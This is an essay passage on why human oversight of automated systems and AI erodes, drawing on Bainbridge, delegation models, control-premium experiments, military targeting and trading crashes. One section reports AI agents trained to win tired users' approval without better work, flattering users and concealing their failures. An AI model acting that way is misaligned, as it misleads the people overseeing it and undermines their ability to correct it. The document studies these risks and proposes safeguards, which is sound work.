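Engineers who automate a plant usually leave its operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that operators who watch the system become worse at taking over.

The problem arises because the machine is usually right. A company installs it because it does the job better than the operator, so checking it is seldom worthwhile. Suppose a loan program makes one serious mistake in every 500 applications, and a proper check takes a loan officer ten minutes. Even an officer who catches every mistake must check applications for about 83 hours, on average, to find one.

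Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also lose skills they don't practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a novice again. The same worry applies to pilots who rely on autopilots. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in the same way. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would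 never acquire those skills.

When the operator has to act, something has gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency cannot do that.

Even a fully attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions one by one as it makes them, because the computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a poor test if the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

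She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it bears directly on the claim that the wish to keep control will keep humans in the loop. The operators wanted control and took it when they could, which presumably also kept them in practice, but they lost it to managers who wanted the plant to run automatically.

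### Why a sensible overseer checks less

Bainbridge's operators lose real authority partly because people get bored and forget. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate, the superior loses it too, even one who never gets bored or forgets.

Suppose the subordinate is a machine. The overseer learns enough about a case to judge it herself with probability *E*, and the machine does so with probability *e*. The machine's proposal takes effect when only the machine has learned enough, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither has, nothing happens.

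| | Overseer decides | Machine's proposal carries the day | Nothing happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.95 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

She has the same formal authority in both rows. The difference in *E* is her own choice. Let *B* be the value to her of the best option, and let α be the share of *B* she can expect from the machine's favored option, which is high when its aims are close to hers. She gets *B* if she has learned enough, and α*eB* on average if she hasn't. The difference is what learning is worth to her, so she should keep checking until a little more checking would cost as much as it gains:

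(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

Here *g*′(*E*) is the cost of raising *E* slightly, which rises with *E*. A better machine, or one whose aims are closer to hers, makes the left side smaller, so she lowers *E*.

The two rows can describe the same person. Suppose α is 0.96, *g*′(*E*) is proportional to *E*, and the stakes are such that she chooses *E* = 0.6 when *e* is 0.5. If an upgrade raises *e* to 0.95, her best choice of *E* drops to about 0.1. She loses most of her real authority but is better off, because she now gets about 92% of *B* on average instead of 79%, for much less work.

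This overseer values control only for its results, but the reassurance depends on people also valuing deciding for its own sake. We can add that to the model as a bonus she receives whenever she makes the decision herself. With these numbers, a small bonus changes little. After the upgrade, a bonus worth 10% of *B* would raise *E* from 0.1 to about 0.22, and the machine's proposals would still be adopted 74% of the time. To keep deciding 60% of cases, she would need a bonus of about 43% of *B*.

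Deference like this is reasonable if the machine is good, its aims are close to the overseer's, and she is right about both. If α were only 0.5, she would do best to keep *E* at about 0.61 even after the upgrade.

Deference is also often riskier than the model implies. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, and that his favorite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. But a lending program may produce a score for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in its data, and a bad loan leaves the lender worse off than making no loan.

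Skills also can't decay in a model of a single decision. Suppose years of deferring have made checking twice as hard, and a recession then makes the program much less reliable, so *e* falls back to 0.5. With her old skills, the overseer would return to *E* = 0.6 and get 79% of *B*. Now she can justify only *E* = 0.3 and gets 64%. If she doesn't notice that the program has become worse, she gets about 51%. Deferring was sensible each day, but it left her less able to decide when the program became less reliable.

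Some experimental evidence suggests that people check less when the machine is better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, according to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with lower-quality AI, who also improved with practice.

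The worse results differ from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the superior gains by deferring. The recruiters may have misjudged how much they could rely on the AI. A recruiter who won't have to work with a bad hire also has less reason to check than the employer would like. The comparison doesn't show whether an employer would do even better by using the good AI without recruiters.

### AI agents

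Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summing it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than its user can study them. Users who face many routine requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue would help to explain high approval rates.

The number of agents also matters. Aghion and Tirole let the burden of checking depend on the superior's total effort across all subordinates. If this burden takes the form assumed above, a user who runs ten equally important agents should check each a tenth as much as she would check a single agent.

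Some users are worse placed than Bainbridge's operators because they have never done the work themselves. A beginner who has an agent write software may never learn enough to judge it. Some experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that an industrial plant would not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training can make the agent better at getting approval without improving its work. In the model's terms, users would overestimate *e* and α, and would lower *E* too far. The paper presents this loop as a risk and offers indirect evidence for it, namely that users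 tend to prefer models that flatter them and that some agents conceal their failures.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This is a good reason to expect the adjustment to be harder, but users may still learn which few actions deserve attention. Also, some of the evidence of mental decline comes from students, essay writing and programmers' own complaints, rather than from measurements of people overseeing agents.

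### Command at machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2024) made the argument about military command in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay for the US Army War College. The title refers to an episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When they can't keep up, they hide the extra chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

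Hill and Gerras expect officers who approve an AI system's recommendations in a fast war to face the same problem. They cannot slow the flow of decisions, help is scarce because everyone is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise. An officer might approve recommendations in bundles, which puts her on the loop for each decision while her superiors still describe her as in it. She might accept recommendations without proper scrutiny. Or she might change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach her, which also costs her commanders some control over the rules.

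The essay's main example is Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Another said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. These remarks fit the argument closely, but they come from two people, and most of the essay is prediction.

Aghion and Tirole's point about urgent decisions supports the prediction. But in a 1972 paper that Bainbridge quotes, people shared a task with a computer, and "when loads were heavy, the men much more often stepped in" and overrode it. Pressure can evidently make people take over as well as defer. They can presumably take over only if they can still do the job by hand fast enough, which is hard to imagine for a Patriot air-defense crew with seconds to fire.

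Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable, because human approval slows a force down even when the human adds nothing. If so, people who have stopped deciding may keep their place only temporarily, since competition gives the organization a reason to remove them.

### Designing for attention

The main reply to the third position is that organizations can design jobs so that people stay attentive and skilled. Mitchell and colleagues list measures of six kinds:

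- **Friction:** The user records her own decision before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Choosing what to ask:** The agent works within set limits and asks only about decisions that need judgment. The user reviews related actions together, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment.
- **Monitoring the overseer:** The organization watches for falling review times or fewer disagreements, and plants known errors to see whether she catches them.
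- **Training:** Overseers regularly do the task without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- **Scheduling:** Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks limit fatigue.
- **Roles:** The overseer has the right expertise, gains nothing from approving, and has no output target that punishes careful review.

Several of these proposals resemble older ones. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overseers should have to give a reason when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they disagree, since agreeing is otherwise always less work.

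Hill and Gerras worry about people reviewing actions in bundles, while Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing them in batches. The two practices differ mainly in purpose. A batch can help the user if it contains a complete piece of work that she has time to inspect. If she groups decisions because she is behind, she knows less about each one.

There is little evidence that the measures would work for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues did not test them. For friction, they cite an experiment in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, though users seem to like such systems less. For planted errors, they cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. They also cite studies of rest and of temporarily handing tasks back to people. These studies are reasons to try the measures, but they don't establish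 that a programmer will stay alert through a year of approving an agent's requests.

In the model, planted errors make checking worthwhile again. Athey, Bryan and Gans find in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organization that wants effort from its human workers may do better to invest less in making its AI reliable. Planted errors could have a similar effect with fewer drawbacks, provided somebody removes them before they do harm. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An organization could reduce that problem by telling overseers that it plants errors and revealing each one afterward.

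An overseer needs more than attention. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight also depends on whether errors are detectable and whether the available interventions work. Even a rested, skeptical loan officer cannot spot a wrong refusal if nothing in the file reveals it.

The measures also cost money. If a loan officer has to reach her own decision before she sees the program's, the bank saves almost none of her time. The bank could require this for one application in twenty, which might preserve her skills, but the program would still decide most of the other nineteen. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. An executive who wants real human decisions therefore has to keep paying for them, even though the program is usually right and the benefit is hard to see.

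In war, waiting for a human decision can take too long. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, but would allow more autonomy when time is short. Hill and Gerras's follow-up podcast for War Room, the college's online journal, includes the blunt objection, "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Bainbridge considered the same problem in plants where a failure can develop within seconds. She thought only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

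## How much people will give up to keep a decision

Whether the wish to keep control keeps humans in the decision loop depends partly on how much they will give up for that control. Economists have measured the control premium, which is the money or performance a person gives up to decide personally, beyond any gain in results.

The control premium, or what people will give up just to keep a decision, is hard to measure because people also keep decisions for other reasons. A loan officer who ignores a program's advice may like deciding, or she may think she is the better judge. If she is wrong about that, she loses money by mistake, and better information could change her mind. A control premium would remain even if she knew exactly how good the program was.

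### Paying to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a two-part game to separate liking control from expecting it to bring better results. One participant, the principal, could keep a decision or delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever held the decision picked a project and chose how much costly effort to put into making it succeed. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent in order to delegate. At that level, she should not care which of them decides.

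Keeping the decision and delegating it at that minimum effort each give the principal known chances of known payoffs, so each amounts to a lottery. In the second part, the experimenters offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and measured how much guaranteed money she would accept instead of each. If she valued deciding only for its results, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about 17% more than the other, so they had been demanding that much extra to give up the decision. Their opinion of the agent cannot explain this, because the minimum effort had already fixed the chances.

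In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting on themselves to answer one quiz question correctly and betting on a partner to answer a different one, for the same prize. Before learning about the bets, participants had estimated the chance of each correct answer. Those estimates already included any overconfidence, so participants who bet on themselves at odds they had rated as worse were giving up expected earnings for control. If participants had only wanted money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, going by their own estimates. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

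An earlier version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes 108 participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware, who bet for a prize of $20. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet, depending on how it was estimated. Participants mostly paid it when it was small. When the two chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% implied by their estimates. When the gap was more than 20 points, or $4 in expected winnings, they almost always took the better bet.

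By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 participants with consistent choices would pay nothing to keep or avoid control, 18 would pay to keep it, and six would pay to avoid it.

These premiums may be underestimates, because participants saw their own estimates beside each bet, which made paying for control look foolish. A separate group that saw the questions but gave no estimates bet on themselves somewhat more often. Still, most participants were unwilling to give up much.

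In both experiments, people who didn't keep the decision had to depend on another person. Someone who hates being subject to a colleague's choices may not mind being subject to a program's, and would then give up less to avoid handing a decision to a machine than to a person. She could also give up more if she finds machines alien.

### Choosing between people and algorithms

The best-known evidence on machines is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants saw forecasts from a person, an algorithm, both or neither, then chose whether to bet on the person or the algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapts this design to test AI models instead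 of people.

This is weaker evidence of a wish for control than it may seem, because people who reject an algorithm after seeing it err may have misjudged its accuracy, which Owens and colleagues would count as a mistaken belief. The three psychologists' follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), is more informative. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* interprets this as a wish to be the author of the result.

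If a small adjustment is enough to satisfy people's wish for control, an organization has to give up very little. A bank could let its loan officers move a program's score by two points in either direction. The officers might then feel that they were deciding, although the program would determine nearly every outcome. People would stay in the decision loop without much real authority, as the third position predicts.

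Other experiments found that people readily take advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. Participants gave more weight to the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Experienced decision-makers may therefore hold on to decisions longer than the average participant, though perhaps because they overrate their own judgment.

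*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which gave a military task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

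Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was randomly right about half the time, so it would have contradicted the respondent's first answer in about half of the rounds. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser agreed with, they switched in almost half of the disagreements. They had little reason to insist on their first answer, because in practice they had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

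Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects automation bias. They estimate that people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most. They interpret this as aversion to AI in the first group, overconfidence in it in the second, and a more balanced view in the third. But the rate includes both good and bad switches, so the people who knew the most may have judged the advice better or just been more stubborn.

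Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes a comparison of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 similar members of the public. The cadets were less than half as likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer, and more likely to check the chatbot's stated confidence. The researchers had wondered whether military pressures would make people trust faulty advice more.

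This fits the argument that armed forces have strong reasons to be careful with their tools. But the academy had made AI a special focus and selects its students, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole. The cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI exciting (79.5% compared with 61.6%), so people can evidently spot a machine's mistakes without wanting to keep it out of decisions.

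### Letting current AI act

Older experiments used algorithms that made forecasts, whereas current AI can also carry out the decision. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people bargain over colored chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help from the same Google language model in each:

- an advisor, which recommended a move that the player could accept or change;
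- a coach, which commented on a move the player had already drafted;
- a delegate, which made the move itself, with no chance for the player to veto it.

Participants could choose on every turn whether to use the help. When asked afterward which kind they would want in future, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. One participant liked the advisor because "I still have full control."

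Groups with the delegate did best. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain from trade, groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment, and access to the delegate added 0.084. The advisor and coach added almost nothing. At first sight, participants passed up about 16% in extra gains to keep control.

That interpretation has several problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues could not rule out that the delegate's benefit was due to chance. They deliberately did not tell participants that the AI bargained better than people, so many may have kept control because they expected to do better themselves. In the games with a delegate, people who never used it to make an offer earned slightly more than those who did. Keeping the decision may have cost them nothing, perhaps because the better bargainers chose to play for themselves.

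The preference for keeping the final say was also much stronger in the questionnaire than in the game. Only 19% of participants said they preferred the delegate, but when it was available, participants used it for 48.5% of their offers, not far below the 54.9% for the advisor. These figures are compatible, since a person can use a delegate happily and still prefer an advisor. Even among players who asked the advisor for an offer, 70.6% submitted its suggestion unchanged.

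Players let the delegate answer other people's offers only 26% of the time, about half as often as they let it make offers. Accepting or refusing an offer is simpler than devising one, so they had less to gain from help. Users of coding agents have a similar choice between approving each edit and letting the agent edit files automatically.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys find widespread support for human control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. It also cites an audit of 844 tasks in 104 professions. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

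People are less protective of particular tasks. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, asking each about nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from booking travel to support during emotional distress. Respondents wanted an AI system that could do the whole task to do all of it in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks and least willing to hand over mental health tasks, for which 32% of answers were "none".

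Wheeler and colleagues emphasize that people want to keep oversight or final authority even when an AI does much of the work. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to schedule appointments but seek approval before confirming them. However, only 8.8% of usable written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did, while 48% included a request for the AI to act or produce the result itself. Respondents who didn't mention approval may have taken it for granted, but approval doesn't seem to be the first thing most people think of when they describe how they want AI to help.

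Expected savings made people more willing to automate a task, but trust in the AI mattered far more. A one-point increase in trust went with a 0.47-point increase in the desired level of automation, compared with 0.07 for expected savings. The small effect of savings is only weak evidence that the wish to keep control will withstand financial pressure, because respondents were imagining the savings. Participants in the quiz experiment, who had real money at stake, responded quite sharply to price.

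Managers are closer to the people whose wish to keep control is supposed to keep humans in the decision loop. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, from first-line supervisors to senior leaders. Those with more authority over decisions were more inclined to adopt AI and argue for it. They may see AI as extending their control, or at least not threatening it, which would make sense if automation mostly takes decisions from their subordinates.

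The experiment also found a reason for resisting AI that has little to do with control. After some managers watched a two-minute video about AI replacing workers, about two in three of them scored below the control group's average on plans to adopt or promote AI. A video about productivity had no significant effect on average. Merritt and colleagues point out that managers can slow or stall AI projects that senior executives want. If managers do this out of concern for jobs or dislike of disruption, people could stay in the loop for a while without anyone insisting on control. But the survey measured intentions minutes after the video, and the managers faced no pressure from their superiors.

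### Comparing the premium with the saving

Suppose a lender who works alone spends half an hour on each loan application and values her time at $40 an hour. A program that decides equally well at negligible cost would save her $20 per application. If she has the control premium that Owens and colleagues measured, she would give up 8% to 15% of her expected profit to decide for herself.

| Expected profit per application | Value of deciding, at 8% | Value of deciding, at 15% | Saving from automating |
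|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $8 | $15 | $20 |
| $200 | $16 | $30 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $80 | $150 | $20 |

She would automate the $100 applications and keep the $1,000 ones. The $200 applications could go either way. With a premium of 8%, she would keep deciding only where the expected profit is above $250, and with a premium of 15%, where it is above about $133. A premium of this size can protect a few large decisions from automation, but it does little to protect the many small ones that companies most want to automate.

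If the program also made better decisions, she would need a larger premium to keep deciding. The delegate's estimated benefit in the bargaining game was 16%. An improvement of that size would outweigh a premium of 8% to 15% even if automation saved no time.

The chief executive of a large bank gets no pleasure from a loan officer's discretion, so her own control premium gives her no reason to pay for it. The officer might accept lower pay to keep deciding. But in the earlier example, a worker costs $5,000 a month and an AI worker that does as much costs $1,000. If the human worker took a 15% pay cut, they would still cost $4,250, and they would have to take an 80% cut to match the AI.

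### Executives and commanders

These calculations apply a premium measured on $20 bets to much larger decisions, where the percentage may differ. Participants gave up about a dollar of their own expected earnings in an 80-minute session. An executive who keeps a decision does so mostly at shareholders' expense, which could make her willing to give up more. When a commander keeps a decision, soldiers may die as a result. That risk could lead him to hand decisions to a better system or to insist on making them himself, and we can't infer which from a quiz. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task doesn't resolve this question either, since they chose it partly because relatively low-ranking personnel would do it.

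The participants in these experiments also had no competitors. Those who paid for control left with a little less money on average, but they could not be driven out of business. The results therefore show that many people will pay something to make a decision themselves, as the first position requires, but not whether a company could keep paying while its competitors did not.

Leaders may also want control more than students do. Owens and colleagues mention that people who score high on a psychological scale of desire for control tend to seek leadership roles. In their experiment, the 18 participants with a clearly positive premium would give up $3.02 on average, more than a third of what a typical bet was worth. If organizations tend to promote people like them, the average premium across all participants understates how much those in charge would pay.

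## Speed: how trading passed to algorithms

In financial markets, a trader who acts slowly loses money to a faster one. Suppose a dealer offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell it at $10.02. If he buys 1,000 shares from one customer and sells them to another, he earns $20. If news then raises the share's value to $10.10, a rival who reacts before the dealer changes his price can buy 1,000 shares at $10.02 and gain $80 at the dealer's expense, as much as the dealer earns from four such rounds of buying and selling.

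People need about 140 milliseconds to react even to a sudden noise, and far longer to read a headline. A computer can change a price in less than a millisecond, so a dealer who insisted on approving every price change would keep losing to rivals who let a program set prices. If competition overrides the wish for control in any field, it should do so in trading.

### What people on the floor decided

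People made many of these deals face to face into the 1990s. In the pits of a futures exchange, members shouted and signaled prices to each other, a method called open outcry. Each trader decided what price to call, whose offer to accept and how much to risk.

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), floor brokers carried out customers' orders. Benefits Canada describes how a broker with a large order for IBM shares would buy a few at a time over the day to avoid driving up the price. Specialists each ran the market in particular stocks, quoting prices, matching buyers with sellers, and trading with their own money when there were too few buyers or sellers.

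Floor traders had good reason to resist screens, because their living depended on a place on the floor and an electronic market would give much the same access to anyone with a terminal. The CFO's *For crying out loud*, written before the euro began, reports that a substantial majority of members of LIFFE, London's futures exchange, wanted to keep open outcry. They wanted control over individual trades, and they had a say in how their exchange worked.

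### How London lost the Bund

LIFFE's most prestigious contract was the Bund future, an agreement to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at a set price on a later date. From November 1990, LIFFE competed for this business with Frankfurt's Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), where members traded on screens. LIFFE dominated for years, but by mid-1997 the DTB had nearly 40% of the market and was gaining about two percentage points a month, according to Euromoney. LIFFE's share then collapsed, according to figures in The Independent.

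| Date | LIFFE's share of Bund futures |
|---|---:|
| Summer 1997 | about 70% (other reports imply 60% to 75%) |
| Early 1998 | 39% |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| One Friday in June 1998 | about 10% |

The last figure comes from a day when LIFFE traded about 31,000 contracts and the DTB about 270,800. The Independent reports that traders on the London floor held a minute's silence that day.

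The DTB needed about seven years to win its first 40% of the market and less than a year to win the next 40%. Traders want to be where other traders are, because they can find a buyer or seller there quickly. Once enough had moved, the rest had a strong reason to follow.

LIFFE responded only after it had lost most of the market. The Independent reports that in early 1998 it cut its fees and decided to build an electronic system, which would run alongside the pits from the end of 1999. *Outcry over Germans' offer to Liffe members* (Patterson, 1998) reports that in April the DTB offered every LIFFE member a free terminal and a six-month trial. A member could support the pit as a matter of policy and still send orders to Frankfurt, so the members' shared wish to keep the floor did not stop them from leaving it.

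LIFFE's pit may not have been a worse place to trade. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that LIFFE and the DTB had similar variable trading costs and contributed about equally to setting prices. Yin (2007) used data on which firms belonged to each exchange and concluded that access mattered most. New EU rules let the DTB admit members across the EU, and its electronic system let them trade without traveling to a floor. So speed was probably not the main reason LIFFE lost, although investors considered the screens quicker and cheaper.

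LIFFE kept its lead for a while in contracts on short-term interest rates. A spokesperson credited open outcry, saying the Bund was a simpler contract and better suited to electronic trading. But LIFFE moved the short-term contracts to screens too, and closed its last pits in 2000.

Traders of Bund futures on the DTB still decided what to buy and at what price, and typed in their orders. They gave up exchanging offers by voice and watching each other. But once a market accepted orders from a keyboard, a program could send them too.

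### New York and the rule for fast quotes

The NYSE automated in stages. In 2003 it began updating its quotes by computer instead of having specialists enter them by hand. Its Hybrid Market, introduced in late 2006 and early 2007, let computers execute most orders without a specialist. This reduced the typical time to complete an order at the market price from about ten seconds to less than one.

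Regulation gave the exchange a strong reason to make this change. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted Regulation NMS. Its Rule 611 stops a market from executing an order at a worse price than another market is displaying, but it protects a displayed price only if other traders can accept it immediately and automatically. Other markets could therefore ignore the best price in the country if it came from a specialist who took ten seconds to answer.

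Rules that bind every competitor can protect human control, but Rule 611 made it harder to keep. The NYSE could have kept specialists in the loop for each trade only by giving up its claim to orders it would otherwise have won. Floor members had also lost control of the exchange, which merged with an electronic rival in 2006 and became a public company.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, the order protection rule, with comments due by August 17 (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). The rule was still in force on August 12, when *SEC's Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate* (Schmerken, 2026) reported that many commenters agreed with the SEC that the rule had scattered trading across too many venues. Repeal would end the legal advantage the rule gives automatic quotes, but a specialist who answered by hand would still have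 faster rivals.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, on an afternoon when markets were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis.

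| Time (p.m.) | What happened | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion | Choose the program and its settings |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini fell about 3% | See the fall and stop the program |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price fell another 1.7% | Almost nothing |
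| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds | Change or cancel an order, if they were very quick |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price began to recover | Start buying again |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many firms' systems stopped trading shares, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000 | Decide whether to resume, trade by hand or withdraw |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. When high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

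The fund company's staff had more control than anyone else. They had 13 minutes between starting the program and the pause, long enough to see the price falling and stop the program, but it kept selling until about 2:51.

Competition doesn't explain why the company used the algorithm. The previous year, it had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on May 6. The company gave up control over the pace of the sale even though no rival was forcing it to sell faster.

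The problem was different for shares, where many trading firms had designed their systems to stop after a large price move so that people could assess the situation. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much their firms had lost and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some firms started trading by hand but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. A significant number withdrew from the market completely.

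These people had real authority over whether their firms traded, and withdrawing was sensible for each firm. But so many withdrew at once that too few buyers were left. The only quotes left for some customers' orders were stub quotes, absurd prices that dealers post to satisfy a duty to quote when they don't want to trade. Bainbridge had warned that people have to take over from automation when the job is hardest, and these staff had to do so during a crash, with too little information and too much to do.

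People did help to end the crash. As they checked their data and systems, buyers returned, and by about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. People could also reverse trades that no one had individually approved. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their pre-crash level.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what Knight's staff saw and did.

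Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before August 1, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked. That server still held an old function that no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, so once activated, it would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

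At 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems began sending staff emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, which gave them almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss. But Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, so people generally didn't read them.

At 9:30 the faulty server began trading. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account whose limit was $2 million. But the monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind as trading increased. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from.

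Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

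Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect the router, and the staff had the formal authority to do so throughout. But they didn't know what was wrong and had no instructions to stop it first and investigate later. Speed mattered mainly because each minute of confusion cost about $10 million.

Knight's managers had passed up an earlier chance to improve their controls. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added safeguards against that error but did not consider more broadly how to stop its systems from sending bad orders. Less than a year after the router failed, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm. The market punished Knight severely for its weak controls, as people who trust companies to keep AI under control would expect, but only after those controls had failed.

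### Limits, kill switches and halts

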